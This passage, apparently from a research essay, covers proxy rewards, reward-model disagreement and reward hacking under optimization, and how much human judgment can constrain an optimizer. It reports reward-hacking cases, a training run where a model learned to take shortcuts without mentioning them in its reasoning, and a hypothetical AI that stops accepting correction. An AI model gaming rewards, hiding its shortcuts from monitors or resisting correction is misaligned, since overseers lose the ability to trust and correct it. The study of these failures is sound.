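Grace also argues from what machine learning has already learned. She replies to Yudkowsky that if value is fragile because it doesn't survive the loss of a component such as boredom, then human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet image generators don't leave out noses, and the eight unselected computer-generated portraits that Grace shows all look normal. A person writing down human values from memory can forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory can forget the nose. A system that learns from large amounts of data makes smaller errors, and Grace can't think of a small difference in values that would be a disaster.

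Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that he would be impressed when the image that a system rates as most face-like looked human. The generator in Grace's example draws typical faces and doesn't search all possible images for the one with the highest face score. Such searches have tended to produce images that look nothing like a person. In the discussion that followed, people pointed out that nobody uses face generators to run such a search, and that the most typical image a generator like this can produce is an ordinary face. Others answered that this was the problem with the analogy, because someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most typical one. That person needs a way to judge essays that still works when a writer or a machine is trying hard to score well on it.

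The image generator is the better model of an AI that imitates typical good behaviour, while Soares's maximally face-like image is the better model of one that searches for the highest score. The technique behind Grace's portraits combines imitation with search. One network produces images while a second learns to tell them from photographs, and the first trains to fool the second. The pictures stay realistic because the second network keeps learning. One participant predicted that if it stopped learning while the first carried on, the images would soon turn strange. Training a language model against a fixed reward model resembles this, because the reward model no longer adapts to what the language model does.

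The analogy has another weakness when values are partial. A generator can learn what a face looks like from enough photographs, but where people's values don't rank two outcomes, there is no ranking to learn. An AI that had learned those values perfectly would still need a tie-break to choose between such outcomes. Grace's point that human values form a region rather than a single point is more relevant here. Grace argues that if an AI's values fall somewhere in that region, the result should be no worse in expectation than leaving the future to some other human. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether one would be content with that human's choice, a question the permissive view also faces.

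### Proxy rewards and gold rewards

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of what happens when a language model is trained hard against a learned score. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score as they did so.

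The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, α reflects how fast it rises at first, and β reflects how strong the later decline is. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

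Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized harder before the gold score fell. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. This comparison of only two sizes suggests that a more capable system does not automatically optimize its score harder. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

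Regressional Goodhart would not normally cause such a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would reward length even where extra length no longer helps.

This partly answers the doubt about real systems, because trained language models do reach the region where a score and its target diverge, without anything like an exhaustive search. But the gold model ranks every pair of responses, so the experiment shows the effect of optimizing a flawed copy of a complete ranking. The argument about partial values requires two rankings that fit the same judgments equally well, with no basis for treating either as the gold one.

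Later work also suggests that the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward, depending on conditions, can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect proxy does not make any one of these patterns inevitable. For example, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks all responses correctly and does no harm. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that the true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of their randomly generated cases.

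### Equally accurate reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of the argument in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, with new seeds but the same training data. For one task, the data were human comparisons of short summaries. The largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, picked the summary that people preferred in 71.4 percent of held-out comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between models. The models were almost equally accurate on this test, and the random seed determined which one each training run produced.

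Eisenstein and colleagues then used each reward model to select the best of n summaries. The table shows how often two of the largest models, pretrained with different seeds, selected the same one. The last two columns show how much the selected summary improved on a single random draw, scored first by the model used to select it and then by a model that was not.

| Summaries drawn (n) | Chance that both models pick the same summary | Gain according to the model that chose | Gain according to the other model |
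|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 62% | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 50% | 1.48 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 40% | 1.78 | 1.35 |
| 32 | 32% | 2.01 | 1.53 |
| 64 | 26% | 2.21 | 1.68 |

This is good evidence that the tie-break decides more as the search gets wider. The seed changed the choice about a fifth of the time with two summaries and about three quarters of the time with 64. Models choosing at random would have agreed on one of 64 summaries 1.6 percent of the time. Even two models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the later seed agreed 43 percent of the time with 64 summaries.

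The evidence on how much this disagreement matters is more mixed. The average loss to one model when another makes the choice grows from 0.15 to 0.53, but the last column is 76 percent of the one before it in every row. Lewis's ellipse gives the same ratio at a correlation of 0.76, where the two functions would also agree about the better of two options 77 percent of the time. So up to 64 draws, or at most about 3 nats, these reward models disagreed more and more often about which summary was best, yet each kept finding summaries that the others also rated highly. The table shows no turning point like the one in the two-goods example, where the value at w = 0.4 began to fall after about eight draws.

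Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point, and there Eisenstein and colleagues did find declines. They scored summaries with a larger reward model than the smallest ones used in training. With those smallest models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average score from −0.40 to −1.78. With the largest reward models, the same change raised the score from 0.79 to 1.73. However, the scoring model was trained on the same comparisons as the other reward models and may have shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those comparisons, rated the summaries as worse under strong optimization even with the largest reward models.

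The reward models also agreed less about how to rank a policy's summaries as training went on, particularly when the penalty was weak. Some of this would happen even if the summaries stayed sensible, because once a policy stops writing obviously bad summaries, the comparisons that were easy to agree on are gone. The same thing happens in the two-goods example once the search reaches the budget line.

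Combining several reward models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores, helped. At n = 64, the larger evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with the average of five models that shared a pretraining seed, and 90 percent with the average of five that had different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty, averaging over different pretraining seeds limited the fall to −0.82 instead of −1.78.

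Ensembles of reward models didn't help when all the members made the same mistake. In a dialogue task, about half the answers were lists after training. In the human data, only about 8 percent were, and preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made errors less likely. All the reward models gave higher rewards for these changes, so averaging their scores could not reveal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty close to their training data but miss it further away, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. These failures resemble the case of the third good, which none of the admissible functions included. They make the outcome worse by everybody's values,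 so they are ordinary proxy failures unrelated to gaps in the value ordering.

The seeds filled gaps in the data, which may or may not be gaps in anyone's values. If people had compared the two summaries that two reward models picked, they might have clearly preferred one. The experiment shows that a set of comparisons can fail to determine the choice, and that this matters more often under stronger optimization.

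### Recent experiments

Later studies confirm that the same comparisons can support quite different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model with the same data, and their scores for identical responses had an average variance above 4. That figure probably overstates the disagreement. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point for each prompt, so two models can give different scores to every response and still rank them all the same way.

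Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, avoid this difficulty by examining the highest-scoring answers. They score every item in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama scored words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma scored words about relationships higher. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with different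 sources and amounts of preference data.

Many people would refuse to rank love and freedom, so they are a better example of a gap in values than two summaries of a forum post. The developer's choice of base model, probably made for cost or performance, determined how the two were ranked. The search was exhaustive but covered only single words, so it shows the direction of the tie-break but not what a policy would do after long training in that direction.

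Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) did that kind of training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They built two proxy reward models, one on Llama and one on Qwen, and matched their accuracy at 79.8 percent by training the stronger Qwen model on fewer comparisons from the same pool. They then trained small language models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against each proxy. Neither proxy could check facts, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details and the Llama proxy to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer.

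Training with the two proxies moved the policies in opposite directions, and the Llama proxy caused most of the divergence. Asked about laws, novels and towns that don't exist, the starting policies invented details 83 to 95 percent of the time. They also left 10 to 21 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Training with the Qwen proxy raised the rate of invented details to 97 to 100 percent. Training with the Llama proxy lowered it to 17 to 30 percent, but those policies left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

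This is close to Carlsmith's example of an AI with a slightly wrong concept of helpfulness. The two proxies predicted equally well which response was better, and 600 steps of training were enough to turn a difference between them into nearly opposite habits. But people's values do settle most of this. They may not settle how readily a model should answer when it is unsure, but hardly anyone would defend inventing a law or refusing almost every factual question. Both policies could have been better by nearly everyone's standards, so the proxies had ordinary errors in addition to disagreeing with each other.

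Overall quality held up better than these habits suggest. Wang and colleagues measured it with a gold score, the average of two larger reward models. Between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which kept the policies fairly close to where they started. Optimization strengthened only the bad habits that raised the proxy score, so the policies didn't become more inclined to accept a user's wrong suggestion, which neither proxy rewarded.

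Wang and colleagues' ensemble result was the opposite of Eisenstein and colleagues'. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two proxies' scores, judges preferred its responses to the starting policy's 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a policy trained with one proxy. Their ensemble had only two proxies rather than five, and Eisenstein and colleagues had also found that taking the minimum usually did worse than averaging. Still, the result suggests that a cautious way of combining completions can make the outcome worse.

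Other recent experiments found much steeper declines. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test examples while its proxy reward rose. Its answers went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on four. They also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologizing until training collapsed.

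Testing a reward model on ordinary examples doesn't reliably predict how well it will work once a policy optimizes against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason in writing before giving a score do better on validation tasks than those that answer directly, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses under optimization. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments slows the decline, though the gains get smaller each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that runs with some random seeds overoptimized so badly that the methods it tested for restarting the policy could not recover them.

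The effects in publicly released models seem milder. Wang and colleagues examined three series of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, at successive stages of training. When the developers trained them on preferences, the share of responses with structured formatting, such as bullet points, rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points. That share stayed flat in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check and uses no reward model. Formatting was also the habit that the Qwen proxy over-rewarded most. People may well differ about how many bullet points they want, but at this level of optimization pressure, filling that gap in the ordering either way does them very little harm.

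## Whether more judgments can close the gaps

One way to fill a gap in the ordering is to ask people for another judgment. On the straight budget line of the two-goods example, one is enough. If people judge (R, 0) to be better than (0, R), they rule out every weight up to 0.5, and (R, 0) is the best point on the line under all the remaining weights. Without that judgment, the choice would depend on a tie-break that could have lost a third of the available value.

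Because value here is a weighted sum of two goods, a verdict on one pair of outcomes settles every other trade-off along the line. Without such structure, a verdict covers much less. In steps of a tenth, there are 11 ways to divide a budget between two goods, 1,001 ways among five, and about 20 million ways among twenty. People who had to judge each division separately would soon fall behind an optimizer. But if value is a weighted sum of the twenty goods, 19 weights determine how all 20 million divisions rank, and about 130 well-chosen verdicts would locate each weight to within 1 percent of its original range. Whether people can add verdicts faster than an optimizer finds new gaps therefore depends mainly on how far each verdict generalizes.

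Whether more judgments can close a gap also depends on whether people have a verdict to give. Some gaps exist only because nobody has asked the question yet, while others remain after people have thought about it because their values don't rank the outcomes. Most of the research concerns the first kind of gap.

### Bans and the outcomes next to them

The programmers in the heroin story know that they don't want an AI to drug anyone, but they haven't told it so in a form that covers every case. In Arbital's account, a ban can seem to work at first, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish. The failure returns when the AI becomes more capable and can consider more options, just as the range of options in the two-goods example widens when R grows.

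One of Arbital's conditions for this problem is that the AI lacks a full specification of what people value. A chess program, by contrast, has an exact definition of which final positions count as a win, so people don't have to keep forbidding bad moves, even though they can't identify every winning move themselves. But if a primitive program that was bad at looking for wins kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, a ban on doing so might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge.

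In terms of partial orderings, each ban is a judgment that ranks one region of outcomes below the status quo. The optimizer chose an outcome in that region for features that neighbouring outcomes share, so its completion of the ordering gives them high scores too. No judgment covers these neighbours yet, and the optimizer moves to the closest one. Arbital concludes that an AI should work within categories of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than choose from every conceivable strategy that isn't banned.

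Google ran something like this experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

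If those features track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as common. The nearest option that escaped the penalty was to take the same shortcut without writing about it, and training moved the model towards doing that. Still, the run fits the pattern only in part. It was small and did not contribute to any production model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model may have avoided the penalty without looking for a way round it, unlike the AI in the heroin story. Hardly anyone would prefer hidden shortcuts to open ones, so people's values do rank these outcomes. The run is evidence that optimization can get around a judgment that covers only part of what people meant. Dragan and Popa present it as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

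### Learning the rule behind the bans

So far, each ban has covered only what it literally mentions. Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, proposes that a system should learn what the bans have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and, when that is banned too, a red one. The robot could instead treat the bans as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vase. It has to generalize anyway, because even "don't break white vases" must apply in every room and every kind of light.

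Armstrong hopes this could go much further. A system told not to break vases, vacuum the cat, bleach paintings or obey drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples would be rich enough. He also asks how to stop the system from learning "manipulate the human" instead.

Readers of the post disagreed about how hard this is. One pointed out that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other vases. Another argued that neural networks tend to find simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" fits everything the system has seen and is simpler than any account of what people want. Another reader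 gave a real example of evasion from a naval wargame played by Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. When a rule change blocked one of its strategies, Eurisko repeatedly found another close to it.

Apollo Research and OpenAI have since developed a test for something close to Armstrong's worry. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) explains that they take copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and use invented documents to teach each copy what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, such as users or the law. They then track whom the model prefers to please. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect the original researchers had reported. A result from one open model is weak evidence, but it suggests that training doesn't always teach a system to care about its grader.

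Learning from bans has a further difficulty when values are partial. A rule that goes beyond the examples also applies to outcomes that people haven't ranked, where it works as a tie-break. For example, Wang and colleagues trained two proxies on comparisons from the same pool, but the proxies pushed language models towards nearly opposite habits on questions with no known answer.

### Which gaps would be catastrophic

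If most wrong choices are harmless, people may only need to close the gaps where a wrong choice would be a disaster. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to define such a disaster precisely. They reject the best possible result as a yardstick, because a result can fall short of it and still be an improvement. The worst possible result is also a poor yardstick, because it is what a malicious AI would aim for, whereas the usual worry is an AI that does damage while pursuing something else.

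They use two other reference points. The baseline value B is the expected value if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value O is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. They define it using the simplest such course, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A result with value V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

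V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

At η = 1, the AI has undone everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary state of the world. The main example is a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. Filling the world with random blocks or with air would destroy the city. Neither would produce a city of giant spiders, which might be the worst result for a player with a phobia.

The definition is hard to apply to partial values because the answer depends on the weight w and on the choice of orthogonal value. In the earlier case, an optimizer replaces a status quo of (0.45R, 0.45R) with (R, 0). At w = 0.4, the value falls from 0.45R to 0.4R. This result is catastrophic to degree 0.43 if the orthogonal value is R/3, the value of a random feasible outcome, but only to degree 0.11 if it is 0, the value of the empty outcome (0, 0). At w = 0.6, the result is an improvement.

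Marklund and colleagues average over the designer's uncertainty about the true reward. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are equally likely, (R, 0) has an average value of 0.5R, so the definition counts it as an improvement on the baseline. Averaging makes sense if one weight is correct and nobody knows which. If the weights belong to different people, the average doesn't show that some of them are worse off.

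### How much people would have to say

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves a lower bound on how much people must tell a very capable AI to keep it safe. A designer has a true reward function, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and sends the AI a message about it. The AI turns the message into a proxy reward function, learns how its environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The message could be a set of comparisons, program code or a written constitution. Only its length in bits matters for the bound, because the proxy can't contain more information about the true reward than the message did. The designer must write the message before knowing which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about.

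This paper sets the threshold for catastrophe between two levels of performance. The higher is the performance of a policy chosen without any information about the world or the reward. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The lower is the performance that results from optimizing a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

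A toy version of the model shows where the bound comes from. Each outcome is independently safe with probability s and receives one of L labels at random. After the designer sends the message, a random draw picks one label, and the AI can bring about only the outcomes with that label. It chooses whichever of these outcomes has the highest proxy reward.

Since the designer can't predict the draw, the proxy needs a safe favourite for most of the labels. Without any information, a favourite is safe with probability s. Raising this probability to v takes at least

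d(v, s) = v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))

bits, which is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and s. Information about the outcomes with one label says nothing about the outcomes with another, so the bits add up. Neglecting some labels to concentrate on others doesn't save anything either, because each further increase in v costs more than the last. The message therefore needs at least L × d(v, s) bits.

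The general theorem has the same form, with 1/p in place of L. A capable AI that tried to bring about a particular outcome would have some probability of success, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such probability for any single outcome.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer wants a 90 percent chance of safety, and there are a million labels. The bound is then 8.5 bits per label, or 8.5 million bits in total. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so people would have to give at least 8.5 million verdicts. That is a lot of work for human judges, but the information would fit in a file of about one megabyte.

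Marklund and colleagues give much larger numbers for an AI that writes and maintains software. In their example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of them. But the bound counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick one out. A terabyte would be necessary only if a random guess had about a one in 2^(8 trillion) chance of being safe.

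### When verdicts carry over

The most important assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes. If that were true of drugs, judging heroin to be bad would give no information about cocaine. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalization. It divides the outcomes into known cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the probability that the AI can reach at least one outcome in a given cell.

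They argue that more judgments are unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the case they examine, the environment is deterministic and either all outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are, so more judgments change neither p nor the bound.

That case is the least favourable to generalization. If each cell instead contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the AI can almost certainly reach some outcome in any cell the designer picks. This brings p close to 1 and lowers the bound from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits. Broad descriptions such as "the power stays on and nobody weakens the safety limits" may be closer to this case, since most circumstances allow many ways to satisfy them. The second theorem therefore relaxes the independence assumption a great deal or not at all,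 depending on how attainability varies within a cell. It still excludes principles that cover several cells at once.

The bound is also high because the designer has to specify everything in advance. In the toy version, a designer who could wait until the label was drawn would need 8.5 bits instead of 8.5 million. Perhaps people can't name a safe outcome and can only approve or reject what the AI proposes. Even then, about 2,300 proposals would give them a 90 percent chance of finding a safe one. Doing this in advance for all million labels would take 2.3 billion proposals.

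Marklund and colleagues see such updating as a promising solution. The AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designer could correct it as it works. But people would have to recognize an unsafe outcome before it happened, and the AI would have to keep accepting corrections, which it has stopped doing by the end of the heroin story.

Another option is to limit optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer sends, there is some proxy and some positive level of pressure at which the AI does better on average than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't specify the level of pressure at which a developer should stop, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

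### What a thousand comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues use a similar model to work out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. The values of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any particular prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. People compare M pairs, without knowing the values or the prompt when they choose the pairs, and the optimized policy has a KL budget of K nats. Its average gain over the starting policy is then at most

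σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Besides the earlier limit on the gain from K nats, the comparisons impose a second limit. They involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. A response that nobody has compared has only an average expected value, so choosing it gains nothing. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses that people compared, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

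Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and doubling that limit takes about 8 trillion comparisons. With p = 0.001, a thousand comparisons support a gain of at most 1.5σ.

The formula also suggests that people would fail to supply comparisons fast enough to keep up with an optimizer. At p = 1, a thousand comparisons stop raising the ceiling once K exceeds 7.6 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches at about n = 5,400. To keep the ceiling rising as n grows, people have to supply about one comparison for every five or six options that the optimizer draws. Each comparison takes somebody's time, while drawing another option takes little compute.

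Aouad and colleagues also show that the ceiling is roughly accurate, using a construction that compares every pair within a small set of responses. With a thousand comparisons, the set can contain 44 responses, and the best of 44 is about 2.2σ above average. Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers would do better. If people always answered correctly, a knockout tournament could use the same thousand comparisons to find the best of 1,001 responses, which is 3.2σ above average. But the tournament's gain also grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement still requires many more comparisons.

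Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a design like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses in place of human judges. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. Each proxy then selected the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

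The predicted form, a + b√(log M), accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks, and for 95 or 96 percent when noise reversed a third of the labels. Straight lines in M accounted for only about half. Curves in log M fitted almost as well as the predicted form, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

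The experiment is also a poor test of the model's explanation. In the model, nobody can improve on average by choosing responses that have never been part of a comparison. In the experiment, the proxies had not been trained on any of the responses to the 128 test prompts, yet using them to choose among those responses still led to better ones. The proxies must have generalized from the training prompts, which the model rules out by assuming that values are independent. Returns still diminished quickly, so the generalization that ordinary reward models provide may not be enough to let people keep up.

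### Principles instead of cases

A principle such as "don't drug people without their consent" covers heroin, cocaine and drugs not yet invented. If a system understands it, people don't have to judge each drug separately. To the extent that the principle really covers responses nobody has compared, the calculation by Aouad and colleagues does not apply. Suppose the value of a response were a weighted sum of twenty features that a system could measure. The 130 or so verdicts that locate the weights would let the system evaluate any number of new responses fairly accurately. The number of comparisons would then hardly limit the gain.

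Marklund and colleagues include constitutions in their model, so their bound still applies when the message is a set of principles. If rewards were independent, a constitution would have to be as long as any other message. A short constitution can work only if many outcomes share the features that make them good or bad and the system can recognize those features.

According to Arbital, a few words probably cannot convey so much. "Poisonous" is one word, but an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be very complicated. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in a weird, worthless way" sounds simple to someone who already knows which ways are worthless. A system without that knowledge would learn little from that phrase, and Arbital argues that a set of labelled examples would probably miss some of what matters.

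Language models start with much of this knowledge because they learned from text that people wrote. In the terms of Marklund and colleagues, that text is part of the message. A terabyte of it can hold eight trillion bits, far more than the 8.5 million in the toy example, though only some of them concern what people value. Developers can also add text, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it used documents to train Gemini 3 Flash towards certain traits and values. This is closer to teaching a principle than to collecting verdicts on cases.

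Principles are less helpful where they conflict. In the two-goods example, "more of the first good is better" and "more of the second good is better" are both true, but together they don't rank any two points on the budget line. Adding principles without saying how to weigh them can widen the gaps, because more values usually leave more options undominated.

People can also judge these conflicts if they have a view on them. But suppose they have no view on (R, 0) and (0, R) and must choose one anyway. They pick (R, 0) 52 percent of the time, perhaps because it appears first on the screen. With 100 answers, this would be indistinguishable from an even split. With 10,000, the standard error is half a percentage point, and a system that learned from the answers would rank (R, 0) higher with high confidence. A strong optimizer would then go to that end of the line, even though the extra answers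 only measured an arbitrary tie-break more precisely. If people had been free to answer that they had no view, the same 10,000 questions would have revealed the gap.

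## Whether leaving the gaps open removes the problem

A system could also record that people have no view, instead of filling the gap. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) develops a method for training on human preferences that distinguishes options people can't compare from options they find equally good. It cites psychological evidence for the distinction. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when options are about equally attractive. In a 2022 study, people who were free to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

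But a system that can identify the gaps still has to act. In the two-goods example, an agent that spends the whole budget ends up at some point on the straight budget line, and the ordering gives it no reason to pick that one. Every rule for acting on a partial ordering therefore needs some way to choose between options that the ordering doesn't rank. Some rules may do less damage than others, and comparing them helps show whether the damage comes from completing the ordering or from optimizing so hard.

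The simplest rule is to pick an undominated option at random. If every point on the budget line is equally likely, the result is worth 0.5R on average at every weight, although the agent may still end up close to (R, 0). The result also depends on how the options are listed. If the list contains a hundred slight variations on (R, 0) and only one on (0, R), a random pick will almost always be close to (R, 0).

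### Compromise between the admissible functions

Maximin picks the outcome whose lowest value across the admissible functions is highest. A point (a, R − a) on the budget line is worth 0.6R − 0.2a at w = 0.4 and 0.4R + 0.2a at w = 0.6, and the other weights give values in between. The lower of these two values is highest at (R/2, R/2), which is worth 0.5R under every admissible function. The maximum at either end weight is 0.6R, so the midpoint falls a sixth short of it, compared with a third if the optimizer had gone to the wrong end of the line for that weight.

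This rule gives every outcome a single number, so it doesn't really leave the gaps open. It isn't quite a completion either, because it ties (5, 3) with (3.8, 3.8), although (5, 3) is better at every weight above 0.4.

The main objection is that maximin compares the values of different functions, and the ordering gives no common scale for them. Suppose the set contains only the functions with w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, which produce the same ordering as the full set. Doubling all the values of the w = 0.4 function changes its units but leaves every ranking the same. That function's value is now higher than the other's everywhere on the budget line, so maximin maximizes only the w = 0.6 function, and the outcome moves from the middle of the line to the end at (R, 0).

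Other compromises have a similar problem. Minimizing the largest shortfall from each function's maximum also picks (R/2, R/2), and adding a constant to one function's values doesn't change the result. But doubling the values of the w = 0.4 function moves the choice to (R/3, 2R/3).

Multiplying the two values solves the problem of units, since doubling one function doubles every product without changing their order. John Nash used such a product in 1950 to determine how two people should divide the gains from a bargain. However, the product depends on where each function's zero lies, and in bargaining the zero is usually what each side would get without an agreement. If the zero is set at the agent's starting point, that point breaks the tie, as the weight did before. Starting from (0.6R, 0.2R), the largest product of gains is at (0.7R, 0.3R), and starting from (0.2R, 0.6R), it is at (0.3R,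 0.7R).

Compromise also depends on the shape of the feasible set. With the inward-bending budget √x + √y ≤ √R, where even the less valuable end is worth more than the balanced point, maximin selects the ends. It ranks them equally, so the choice between them has to be made some other way. With a straight budget and twenty people who each care about a different good, maximin gives each person a twentieth of what they could have had.

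Neth points out that a set of proxies can't protect something that all of them leave out, and the same is true of admissible functions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, taking the lower of two proxies' scores did worse than using a single proxy.

### Changing the status quo only when every function agrees

Another rule keeps the status quo unless the ordering ranks a change as an improvement. That rule would have protected the person with w = 0.4 when an optimizer replaced (0.45R, 0.45R) with (R, 0).

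The rule still leaves a tie to break. From that status quo, an optimizer with w = 0.55 would choose (0.75R, 0.25R), which is as far towards its preferred end as the rule permits. This split is worth 0.55R at w = 0.6 and exactly 0.45R at w = 0.4, so the whole benefit goes to the person with w = 0.6 and none to the person with w = 0.4.

The rule never blocks a change that the ordering ranks as an improvement, but it can block any other change. If the status quo is (R, 0), the rule forbids the agent to move to any other point on the line, even though moving to (0, R) would raise the value by 50% at w = 0.4. This holds whether (R, 0) came about through careful thought or an earlier arbitrary choice.

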